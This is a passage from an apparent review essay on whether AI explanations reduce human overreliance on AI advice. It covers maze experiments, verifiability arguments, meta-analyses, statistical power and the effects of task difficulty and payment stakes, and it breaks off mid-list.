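
In Study 4, every participant did half the mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents, in random order. Half the participants saw the drawn route, and the other half saw only the prediction. Higher pay reduced overreliance, as the account predicts. The drawn route also reduced it. Because the participants were new and the task was the same, this second finding is close to a direct replication of the hard-maze result, though by the same team.

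The size of the payment effect is harder to explain by a calculation based on money. This study included one extra AI error, so the AI was right on only 75% of the test mazes. By the formula above, a perfect check was worth 12.5 cents at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one. If people were mainly weighing cash against effort, this fiftyfold increase should have changed their behaviour greatly, yet the drawn route had a much larger estimated effect than the pay. Participants in the first three studies earned nothing extra for a correct answer and still rejected many wrong exits. They must have had other reasons to get the mazes right, and the researchers report that some people enjoyed them.

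In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people accepted the AI's suggestion without attempting the problem themselves about half the time. Two schemes that paid bonuses for independent work cut this to 13% and 20%. But the bonuses reduced reliance on the AI even where it did better than humans, as well as where it did worse, so they also caused underreliance. Study 4 measured only overreliance, so its result alone can't show whether higher pay helped people tell good advice from bad or just made them less willing to accept advice.

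#### What people will give up for an explanation

Study 5 measured how much participants valued explanations, using a method from psychology called cognitive effort discounting. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's prediction and earning 50 for doing it with an explanation as well. The offer for the explanation option fell each time they chose it and rose each time they refused it. After five choices, the difference between the last offer and 100 credits estimated what the explanation was worth to them.

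By the workshop paper's estimates, people gave up about 25 credits for a drawn route on medium mazes but only about 7 for written directions. On easy mazes, a drawn route was worth about 10 credits. A hundred credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes and 5 cents on easy ones, so a drawn route was worth about 2.5 cents on a medium maze and 0.5 cents on an easy one.

Someone who intended to accept the AI's answer regardless would have no reason to pay for an explanation, so these prices are some evidence that people wanted the explanations in order to do the task properly. The prices also measure the explanations' usefulness independently of overreliance. Without such a measure, researchers can always account for a failure to reduce overreliance by deciding afterwards that the explanation took too much effort to check.

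### Why most explanations do not allow checking

Fok and Weld focus more on whether people can check an AI's answer than on whether they choose to. They argue that an explanation can help a person and an AI achieve complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, so even an accurate account of the AI's calculations is no help if nobody can tell from it whether the answer is right. In their view, it doesn't much matter whether the explanation describes how the AI reached the answer, and an invented justification is good enough if it shows that the answer is correct.

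They compare useful explanations to the solutions of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an enormous search, but anyone can check one by looking at each connection once. A maze is similar, because following a route drawn through it is much quicker than finding one.

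Most explanations in this field show which features influenced the AI. Fok and Weld give two reasons these explanations seldom help. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, so the explanation looks fine. Or it may be right for a bad reason, and people may then reject a correct answer. Even if they don't reject it, they still have to solve the case themselves, so they save no time.

Whether an explanation helps a reader check an answer depends on more than its format. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that answers "Where was Albert Einstein born?" by highlighting a sentence in a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm, which lets a reader confirm the answer. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the review may still end by calling the film terrible.

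For some tasks, no explanation can let people verify the AI's answer. Nobody can confirm from a defendant's file whether that person will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Predicting reoffending is a standard task in this research, as are medical decisions and spotting fake reviews. Fok and Weld think most tasks allow little checking.

As evidence, they sort 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that in 24 of them the explanation did not enable verification. Twenty-one of these showed no complementary performance, and in the other three people also achieved it without explanations, so none of the 24 clearly showed that explanations produced it. In the remaining five, which include the maze experiment, the explanation did enable verification, and all five showed complementary performance.

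Such a clean split deserves some suspicion. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations enabled verification, so hindsight may have influenced their judgement. The 29 results also differ in the task, the AI's accuracy and much else. Complementary performance is a demanding test that an explanation can fail even if it reduces overreliance, for example when the AI is far more accurate than the people it advises.

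A better test would involve predicting the results in advance, and Fok and Weld propose one, though they did not run it. In their modified maze task, people must find which of three exits has the shortest route, and the AI draws its route to the exit it recommends. They expect this explanation not to help, because a valid route to one exit doesn't show that the others are further away. They expect it would help if the AI drew the shortest routes to all three exits.

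Their claim that explanations help *only* through verification is probably too strong. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that usefulness and verifiability coincide only if an explanation directly reveals the right answer. An explanation can also be useful because it correlates with the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time overall, but only 40% when it cites a patient's postcode. A doctor who knows this can't verify any single recommendation, but would do better to reject recommendations that cite the postcode when there are only two options. Fok and Weld allow for something similar when they say a lung scan diagnosis should raise concern if the AI highlights a mark outside the lung, but they think such obvious warnings are rare.

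### Are mazes a special case?

The obvious objection to the maze studies is that the task was almost ideal for explanations. The AI was simulated, and the researchers drew its routes so that a wrong answer always came with an illegal route and a right answer always came with a legal one. Participants could learn this pattern in training, even though a route through a wall doesn't by itself prove that an exit is wrong, because another route might lead there. The AI never gave a right answer with a bad explanation or a wrong answer with a plausible one, the two failures that Fok and Weld consider typical. They themselves describe the maze example as unusual.

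Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that real systems don't produce such perfect explanations, and that highlights on text or images usually give only part of the reason for a prediction. They also found in pilot studies that small interface changes, such as adding a progress bar or naming the AI, affected the results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) accepts that the cost-benefit theory can account for why explanations sometimes fail, but says its limitations prevent it from generalizing to people working with explainable AI.

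They reply that the earlier experiments were also a special case, because they used tasks where checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the problem. Someone who has to read a written argument about a passage might as well read the passage. Someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from an AI's list of calories per ingredient, because each figure also needs checking. They suggest that in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the reviews were too easy to need an explanation, and the arguments for the LSAT questions were too complicated to save any work.

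This reply refutes the claim that explanations can't reduce overreliance, since one clear counterexample is enough. It accounts less well for the earlier results, because nobody measured how much effort checking took in those experiments, and calling the materials "too easy" or "too complicated" could explain away almost any null result. Researchers could test this account by measuring a price like the one in Study 5 before running an experiment on overreliance.

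Before their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with an AI's help. The text was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. None of the results came near statistical significance, so the researchers stopped early and did not report the figures. They then switched the task to mazes and changed their statistical approach.

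The researchers think five paragraphs were not really harder than one, because people could skim for key words. In the hard version without explanations, at least 7 of 17 participants in one study and 17 of 57 in the other described skimming, scanning or searching. This view is reasonable and fits the account, since a highlighted answer may be easy to check but saves little effort if people could find the answer quickly anyway. But the researchers reached it only after the prediction had failed, on a task much closer than mazes to how people use AI. A 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues also conflicts with the maze result on difficulty.

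The effort of checking can't by itself explain why, in the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the model's formula often stayed closer to a badly wrong estimate than people who didn't. If only effort mattered, an explanation could at worst be useless, because people can always ignore it. To explain an increase in overreliance, we have to allow that explanations also change what people believe about the AI or where they direct their attention.

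More recent work supports one part of the account, that a better format makes checking more successful. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked a language model's reasoning for mistakes. They judged it correctly 73.5% of the time when it was plain text, and between 80.6% and 85.6% with three interactive formats, which also let them finish faster. But checking was the participants' assigned task, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would choose to check when they could just accept the answer.

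*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. People judged whether an AI's answers were true. Some had only the source document, some also had passages that software had retrieved from it, and others had an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made people more efficient without making them less accurate overall. Compared with people who had only the document, those with the passages relied on the AI less, and those with the written explanation relied on it more. If making checking easier were enough to reduce uncritical acceptance, both kinds of help should have reduced it. The paper suggests that people may have avoided effort by accepting the AI's answer when it was hard to check. Both kinds of help saved work, but only the passages gave people more reason to look at the source.

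## The case that the evidence is too weak for a general claim

The main results so far can all be right without showing that explanations generally mislead or help people. People who saw a model's formula often stayed closer to its badly wrong estimate of an apartment's price, while people who saw a drawn route through a hard maze accepted fewer wrong exits. Both results are fairly solid for their own tasks, but a sceptic objects to generalising from either one because the experiments are mostly small, differ in many ways at once and are rarely repeated.

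A meta-analysis is the obvious way to look for a general rule, because it combines many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Three meta-analyses cover AI explanations.

### What the meta-analyses found

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, combined experiments on classification tasks. They included studies that reported average accuracy and assigned each participant to only one condition, since participants can carry over what they learn from one condition to another. Nine articles qualified, and six compared AI help with and without explanations.

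Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used similar rules but found 27 articles with 33 studies. Haag accepted three kinds of explanation: those that show which features mattered, those that show similar examples, and counterfactuals, which show how a case would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Haag excluded studies in which people had to guess the AI's prediction.

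Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked a broader question in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They preregistered a search for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They included 106 experiments from 74 papers. They compared the combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so a positive result means that the two together outperformed both (complementary performance).

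| | Results combined | Baseline | Effect (95% interval) | Variation beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 11 comparisons, 999 observations | AI prediction only | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| Haag | 68 comparisons, 7,706 people | AI prediction, sometimes with a confidence score | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 370 effects, 142 of them with explanations | the better of person alone and AI alone | with explanations −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06), without −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 98% across all effects |

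The effects are expressed in standard deviations, which means the difference between two average scores is divided by the typical spread of individual scores. I² is the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't account for.

Haag's estimate is the best available answer to whether explanations improve accuracy over a prediction alone, and it is tiny, at 0.09 standard deviations. In the comparisons that Schemmer and colleagues combined, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 12 percentage points, which would make the gain between half a point and one point. The estimate seems stable. Haag also arrived at 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18, in an earlier version with 16 studies, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024).

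The figures from Vaccaro and colleagues are less informative about explanations. They come from different sets of experiments, with different tasks and AIs, so the gap between −0.25 and −0.21 doesn't measure what an explanation adds to a prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets and suggest that researchers give explanations less emphasis, but such a loose comparison is weak support for that suggestion. They also say they had too few studies to test whether explanations work differently with different types of AI.

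#### Study quality and explanation type

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort its result. Common problems were dropping participants after the experiment had started and not explaining how participants were assigned to groups. In studies with a low risk of bias, the gain from explanations was only 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14). It was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in high-risk studies, and the three groups of studies differed significantly (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its interval, −0.01 to 0.15, includes zero.

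Only four studies had a high risk of bias, so the size of the trend is uncertain. Haag was also lenient in rating studies as low risk when their only problem was a lack of preregistration, reasoning that it is uncommon in many of these research areas.

The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). The effect was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. But the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are each more than 0.4 wide, so the analysis could have missed fairly large differences. The estimates also change as studies are added. In Haag's 2024 version, counterfactuals had an effect of 0.17.

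#### How much the effect varies

An average near zero could mean that explanations do almost nothing in any setting, or that they help in some settings and harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall. It runs from −0.59 to 0.74, which includes both substantial harm and substantial benefit.

Two of their data points come from experiments in one 2021 article by Alufaisan and colleagues. Both experiments had 50 people per group and tested the same kind of explanation, a short rule that was enough to determine the AI's prediction. The effect of the rules was −0.55 (−0.95 to −0.15) when people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and 0.28 (−0.11 to 0.68) when they predicted incomes.

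Haag's data somewhat support the opposite reading, that explanations usually have very little effect. Removing five unusual comparisons out of 68 lowered I² from 50% to 15% and hardly changed the average. This is only moderately reassuring, because removing the worst-fitting results always makes the rest look more consistent.

The two meta-analyses also define an explanation differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, so two of their 11 comparisons tested confidence scores. This definition also meant they had to exclude Bansal and colleagues' experiment from this comparison, because it has no prediction-only condition. Haag counted a prediction with a confidence score as AI help without an explanation, so the same display can be the treatment in one meta-analysis and the baseline in the other.

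### Accuracy is the wrong outcome for this question

All three meta-analyses pool measures of performance, which for Schemmer and colleagues and Haag means accuracy, and none pools acceptance of wrong advice. As the beer-review arithmetic showed, accuracy can stay almost flat while overreliance changes. An average effect of 0.09 on accuracy is therefore compatible with explanations that raise overreliance, lower it or leave it unchanged.

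Schemmer and colleagues describe two experiments in which explanations seemed to change people's decisions without a clear change in accuracy. In a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues, participants, about 15 per group, chose insulin doses with an AI's help. Explanations did not significantly change their accuracy, but people who saw them followed the AI significantly more often, whether it was right or wrong. In a 2020 study by Carton and colleagues, people judged whether online comments were toxic with help from a real classifier. Accuracy was 52.5% with the prediction alone and between 51.8% and 52.6% with three kinds of highlighting. Yet people with highlights tended to miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, so the highlights seem to have changed which mistakes people made in a way that overall accuracy doesn't show.

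There appears to be no pooled estimate of overreliance itself. Raees and Papangelis reviewed the studies best suited to producing one, but they did not pool the results, and they describe the measures in use as fragmented. By their count, an intervention improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Not all of those interventions were explanations, and the count ignores the size and precision of each result. The closest to a pooled estimate is the signal-detection analysis of 16 explanation conditions described earlier, which found no clear pattern in either d′ or c.

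#### Two ways to decide badly

A pooled estimate of overreliance would still be hard to interpret, because people can lose accuracy either by following the AI too often or too seldom, or by following it on the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should measure these two losses separately. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and they treat the person's ability to tell situations apart and form accurate beliefs about them as a separate matter.

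Suppose an AI classifies 100 photographs into two categories. It is right on 90% of the 50 sharp ones and 40% of the 50 blurry ones. The best policy is to follow it on the sharp photographs and reject its answers on the blurry ones, which gives 45 + 30 = 75 correct answers. A participant who follows the AI 80 times and rejects it 20 times, without regard to blur, gets 59 right. If all 20 rejections had been on blurry photographs, the score would have been 69.

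| | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Best possible use of the AI | 75 |
| Follows the AI 80 times, rejects only on blurry photographs | 69 |
| Follows the AI 80 times, ignores blur | 59 |
| Follows the AI 50 times, ignores blur | 50 |
| Always follows the AI | 65 |

The participant falls 16 points short of the best score. Following the AI too often accounts for 6 of those points, and failing to separate sharp from blurry cases accounts for the other 10.

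Now suppose a warning makes this participant reject half of all recommendations, still without regard to blur. Overreliance drops from 80% to 50%, but the score also drops, from 59 to 50. An explanation that led the participant to accept every recommendation would raise overreliance to 100% and the score to 65. Neither change addresses the larger loss, which an explanation would do only if it drew attention to the blur. Neither overreliance nor accuracy alone can show whether it did.

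### Whether participants find out when the AI was wrong

Experiments on explanations differ in many details that a meta-analysis averages over, such as whether participants are told the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, they have trouble learning what a bad explanation looks like.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. In the typical study, people completed one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only ten of the 74 included a condition with feedback.

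| | Effects | Performance against the better of person and AI alone (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The estimated difference is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. If so, the flat average that Vaccaro and colleagues found would mix two opposite results and mostly reflect the more common kind of study.

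This idea is plausible, but its support is thin. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, as Berger and colleagues point out, so those with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. The interval around the estimate for explanations with feedback includes zero. The table also has 172 effects with explanations, whereas the supplement to Vaccaro and colleagues' preprint lists 142, even though Berger and colleagues say they took this coding from the original data.

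More importantly, the baseline is again whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. On this measure, the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which gave feedback after every case, counts as a success for explanations, even though they produced no measurable improvement over confidence scores alone. The maze studies also only partly fit the pattern, because the drawn route reduced overreliance even though participants got feedback only during practice. An experiment that randomly assigned both feedback and explanations and measured acceptance of wrong advice would be much more convincing than any of these comparisons.

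### What small groups can detect

The number of people in each group limits how small an effect an experiment can detect. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

d = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

where *n* is the number of people per group and d is in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the cut-off for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for an 80% chance. Very small groups need a slightly larger difference than the formula gives.

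Converting this to percentage points requires a standard deviation for individual rates of overreliance. A reasonable guess is 25 points when each person sees about eight wrong recommendations, since chance alone would produce a standard deviation of up to 18 points.

| People per group | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations | The same in points of overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 | 23 |
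| 50 | 0.57 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 394 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 1,940 | 0.09 | 2 |

With 20 people per group, a study could be expected to detect an effect of explanations on overreliance only if they changed it by almost a quarter of the scale. With 50 per group, the change would have to be about 14 points.

If explanations raise overreliance by 5 points, a study with 50 people per group will detect the increase only about one time in six. An increase has to reach about 10 points to be significant in a study of that size, so any significant increase will be at least double the true one. A set of such studies would contain many null results and a few large increases, which is roughly the pattern in this literature. The same pattern would appear if the effect differed between tasks, so small samples aren't the only possible explanation.

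Groups this small are common, though the apartment-price studies are an exception. The group with explanations had 15 people or fewer in four of the 11 comparisons that Schemmer and colleagues combined, and more than 80 in only one. Haag's larger set averages about 113 people per comparison across both groups.

Claims about when explanations help are harder still to test. To show that an explanation helps 10 points more on hard tasks than on easy ones, a researcher needs four times as many participants as for a simple 10-point effect, because the study needs four groups instead of two and twice as many people in each. Many proposed conditions for overreliance, such as difficulty or expertise, require this kind of test.

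More participants also can't make up for a shortage of AI mistakes, such as the eight in the beer-review task.

### Research practice

Low statistical power is most damaging when researchers can also choose among many ways to analyse their data. A study of AI advice might measure agreement, switching, accuracy or trust, and split the results by task difficulty or by whether the AI was right. If explanations had no effect and a researcher ran five independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 23%. Preregistration helps because it commits the researcher to a test in advance.

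Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, thinks the field has mostly ignored such safeguards. Collins works on the use of AI in financial decisions and has read hundreds of these experiments looking for ideas to apply. He reports weak theory, very little preregistration, small samples and flexible analysis. By his estimate, fewer than 10% of the papers had open data. When he emailed researchers asking for data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, but most never answered. He notes that major conferences in the field encourage authors to share materials but don't require it.

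These are one practitioner's impressions. Collins did not sample papers systematically or publish a count, and his reading covers all of human-AI interaction, not just explanations. Still, researchers who tried to combine the experiments met some of the same problems. Haag excluded eight reports because the standard deviations were missing and the authors did not supply them. When Berger and colleagues looked at how people learn over time, they had data on individual trials for only three studies, and they remark on how few datasets are public. Their reanalysis was possible because Vaccaro and colleagues had posted their data.

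Selective publication is harder to assess. Haag found no statistical sign of it in the comparison between explanations and AI help alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found none in their main comparison but found signs of it in results comparing people with and without AI help. The usual tests check for a surplus of small studies with large effects and can miss other kinds of selection.

Practice is not uniformly poor: the apartment-price studies were all preregistered, and Vasconcelos and colleagues disclosed the two Wikipedia studies that they had abandoned.

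### One exact repeat or many different tests

Two influential experiments from 2021, one by Bansal and colleagues and one by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing functions, appear to have no published direct replication. The later study that reused the LSAT arguments from Bansal and colleagues did not repeat their whole experiment. The closest things to direct replications in this literature, on apartment prices and hard mazes, came from the original teams.

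Collins doubts that many replications will follow. In psychology, other laboratories could repeat many studies cheaply, and in one large project only 36% of the results replicated. But experiments with AI often depend on a custom model and interface, which outsiders would have to rebuild. He expects practitioners to discard what doesn't work without anyone publishing a failed replication.

Defenders of the field can reply that exact repeats matter less than they seem to. Designers want to know what explanations do across many tasks, and an exact repeat of the beer-review experiment would only add evidence about beer reviews. Berger and colleagues make a related argument that researchers should systematically explore the range of possible experiments, because the choices of task, feedback, incentives and participants all affect the conclusion.

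The statistics support this reply. The estimates by Schemmer and colleagues imply that the true effect of explanations on accuracy varies between comparisons with a standard deviation of about 0.27. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people to estimate the average effect across tasks. If everyone does the same task, with 1,000 people per group, the standard error is 0.28, almost entirely because that one task may be unusual. If the researchers use 20 different tasks with 50 people per group, the standard error is 0.08. Each of the 20 experiments would be too small to interpret alone, but together they would be far more informative than the single large one. The 0.27 figure is very uncertain, but using many tasks keeps its advantage unless the effect hardly varies.

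But the calculation assumes that all 20 experiments use the same measure and that researchers publish every result. The existing conceptual replications meet neither condition, because they measure reliance in different ways and unpromising studies can go unpublished, as the two on Wikipedia text nearly did. A failed conceptual replication is also easier to explain away than a failed exact one, because people can always blame the new task.

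Researchers could repeat the beer-review task with the original eight AI mistakes to help show whether the 2021 pattern was a fluke. The same study could add several dozen new mistakes to help show whether the pattern depended on those eight. It could also include a prediction-only condition alongside the confidence scores.

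## Whether task difficulty, stakes and time pressure decide the outcome

Even if explanations have no single effect across tasks, their effect might depend on how hard the task is. Here two experiments point in opposite directions. In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a drawn route greatly reduced overreliance on hard mazes, while easy mazes left almost none to reduce. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that highlighted words reduced overreliance on easy decisions. The benefit vanished as decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones it may have turned into harm. (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, who ran the 2020 study of income predictions, are a different team.)

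### The biography experiment

Zhang and colleagues recruited 200 native English speakers with degrees on Prolific. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The AI was a real text classifier with 89% accuracy. The 103 people in the prediction-only condition saw just its answer, while the other 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer. Each person labelled nine biographies without AI and then 19 with it, including five that the AI got wrong. They received no feedback and no accuracy figure.

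The researchers defined difficulty as disagreement among people who had no AI. If *m* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*m* − 0.2)/0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers spread evenly over the five professions. A biography on which 60% agree scores 0.5. The score doesn't depend on whether the popular answer is right, so a biography that nearly everyone misclassifies the same way counts as easy.

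The analysis covers 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. The easiest describes a woman who began her career at an elementary school, and the AI classified her as a professor. The hardest describes a woman who founded a centre that helps children with learning difficulties. The AI classified her as a psychologist, but the correct answer was teacher.

Zhang and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression to estimate the odds that someone agrees with a wrong prediction, allowing people to differ in how readily they agree and in how much difficulty affects them. At a difficulty of zero, the odds of agreement were 3.0 times as high without highlights as with them (95% interval 1.3 to 6.8, p = 0.03). The benefit of highlights shrank significantly as difficulty rose (p = 0.039). In the fitted model, it reaches zero at a difficulty of 0.50, and for the hardest biography the odds of agreement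 are about 1.3 times as high with highlights as without.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. Only three of the 14 biographies score above 0.50. The researchers also grouped the biographies by difficulty and fitted a separate model to each group. These models imply the following rates of agreement with the AI's wrong answer for a typical participant:

| Biographies | No AI | Prediction only | With highlights | Highlights against prediction only |
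|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3) | 4% | 21% | 13% | p = 0.14 |
| Medium (8) | 26% | 48% | 43% | p = 0.21 |
| Hard (3) | 51% | 74% | 77% | p = 0.59 |

None of the three differences is significant on its own, and the one on hard biographies is tiny. The accuracy results don't show a reversal either, since people with highlights chose the right profession on hard biographies slightly more often than people without them (about 20% against 18%). The benefit did not change significantly with difficulty (p = 0.118).

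Even the p-value of 0.039 is probably too low. The model doesn't allow for differences between biographies other than their difficulty, and with only 14 of them, a few odd ones could produce the trend. The team had also expected a different pattern, with no effect on easy decisions and harm on hard ones. The experiment is some evidence that highlights help on easy decisions, but very little evidence that they do harm on hard ones.

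On the hard biographies, participants gave the AI's wrong answer about half the time before they had seen any prediction (the no-AI column), so agreement was not always a sign of the AI's influence. The researchers had tried to prevent this by choosing biographies on which most of 12 volunteers disagreed with the AI. The prediction alone raised agreement by 17 points on easy biographies and by 22 on both medium and hard ones. So most of the steep rise in measured overreliance from easy to hard biographies comes from people's own more frequent mistakes.

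### Hard to solve and hard to check

Zhang and colleagues point out that they define difficulty differently from the maze studies, where a larger maze takes more effort but anyone who persists will find the exit. Their hard biographies take no longer to read than the easy ones, but several answers are plausible. They suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against.

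The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that explanations help most when a task is hard to solve and the explanation makes the answer easy to check, though this is an inference that no experiment has tested directly. On hard mazes, the answer was hard to find but easy to check, because people could see whether the drawn route went through a wall. Highlighting "learning difficulties" in a biography would show why a classifier chose psychologist, but only someone who already nearly knows the answer can judge whether that is a good reason.

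| | Easy to check with the explanation | Hard to check with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to solve | Easy mazes, drawn route: almost no overreliance to reduce. Easy biographies, highlights: probably lower overreliance. Beer reviews, highlights: apparently higher overreliance, but no significance test | Almost empty, because anyone who can easily solve a case can check an answer by solving it |
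| Hard to solve | Hard mazes, drawn route: much lower overreliance | Hard mazes, written directions: no measurable difference from prediction only. Hard biographies, highlights: no clear difference. Apartment prices, visible formula: people stayed closer to a badly wrong price in three of four studies |

The bottom row fits the inference, but its left-hand cell has only one task from one team. The top row fits less well, because people could easily solve both the easy biographies and the beer reviews, yet highlights seem to have lowered overreliance on one and raised it on the other. The effort of checking can't explain that difference, so the highlights may have worked by directing attention to helpful or misleading words. The table also has the same weakness as Fok and Weld's sorting of studies, because anyone who fills it in already knows the results.

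A better test could start from the three-exit maze that Fok and Weld proposed, in which people look for the exit with the shortest route. Researchers would randomly assign people to large or small mazes and to one of three displays: the AI's recommendation alone, the recommendation with a route to that exit, or the recommendation with the shortest routes to all three exits. Only the third display would make the answer easy to check.

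If the inference is right, showing three routes should reduce overreliance much more on large mazes than on small ones, and showing one route should have little effect on mazes of either size. If difficulty itself makes explanations more useful, both displays should help more on large mazes. If difficulty makes explanations less useful, neither display should help more on large mazes.

A separate group should first measure how long each maze takes to solve and how long an answer takes to check, so that nobody can assign mazes to cells afterwards. Under the earlier assumptions about statistical power, detecting a 10-point difference in benefit between large and small mazes would require about 200 people per group. Such designs are rare, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often leave out task difficulty when they measure appropriate reliance.

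### What a right answer is worth

In the maze payment experiment, higher pay reduced overreliance, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Other experiments had less consistent results, and most did not vary explanations.

The largest set of experiments is in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people on Prolific. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could say that they didn't know. The researchers gave some participants access to advice from a real language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and chose questions that it nearly always got wrong. They also varied the stakes in three of the experiments, but did not compare advice with and without explanations.

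When there were stakes, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The table gives the share of questions that people answered wrongly, which is the share left after subtracting correct and "I don't know" answers.

| Experiment | People | How advice appeared | Wrong answers with advice: no stakes, stakes | Wrong answers without advice: no stakes, stakes |
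|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 812 | on request | 89%, 81% | 55%, 46% |
| Study 3 | 843 | on request | 87%, 76% | 40%, 32% |
| Study 4 | 853 | automatically | 92%, 79% | 38%, 34% |

Stakes reduced wrong answers among people with advice, but these people still answered wrongly far more often than people without advice. People also asked for advice less often when money was at stake, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Marcoccia and colleagues infer from this and from the rise in correct answers that people followed the AI less. They don't report how often answers matched the AI's, so these figures are only an indirect measure of overreliance. Stakes also reduced wrong answers among people without advice, so part of the change probably came from general caution.

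Under the payment rule in Study 4, people with advice still lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, though they could have avoided any loss by always answering "I don't know". Their confidence may explain why they didn't. With equal gains and losses, answering pays on average whenever someone is more than 50% sure. In Study 2, the only one of the three to ask about confidence, people with advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average. Someone who already believes the answer has little reason to become more cautious when the stakes rise. Confidence can't be the full explanation, though, because people without advice averaged only 38 and still declined just 21% of the questions.

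Since the AI was almost always wrong, these experiments, like the maze payment experiment, can't show whether incentives improved discrimination.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that higher stakes increased overreliance. The study analysed data from 52 people on Prolific, who diagnosed a made-up bone disease from images of virtual creatures, first alone and then with recommendations from a real image classifier. The classifier was right on 28 of the 40 images. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the promised bonus was £1.50. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the promised bonus was £4.50 and the accuracy target was higher. Nobody saw explanations, so the experiment tests only how stakes affect the use of recommendations alone.

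The higher-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it accepted significantly more wrong recommendations. Following the AI every time would have given 70% accuracy, too low to earn the larger bonus, which fell to nothing at 75%. Johnson suggests that people were too unsure of their own judgement to check the AI and deferred to it under pressure. That would fit the distinction between solving and checking, since extra effort does little to help someone who can't tell whether an answer is right.

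The result needs to be replicated in a larger study. With groups of 24 and 28 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The median rating of the diagnoses' importance was five out of five in both groups, so it isn't clear that the higher-stakes group felt more was at stake. According to the abstract, people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the published estimates imply a milder pattern. At low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first answer, while at high stakes the time they took made almost no difference.

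Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied explanations as well as pressure. Their 302 participants from Prolific judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a real classifier that was 86% accurate overall but wrong on half the reviews in the study. Of these participants, 99 saw only its prediction, 102 also saw highlighted words, and 101 saw a short reason written by ChatGPT. They gave a first answer, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. Everyone worked under three conditions, with eight reviews in each:

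- a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer
- the same bonus, and a loss of 80 cents for each wrong answer
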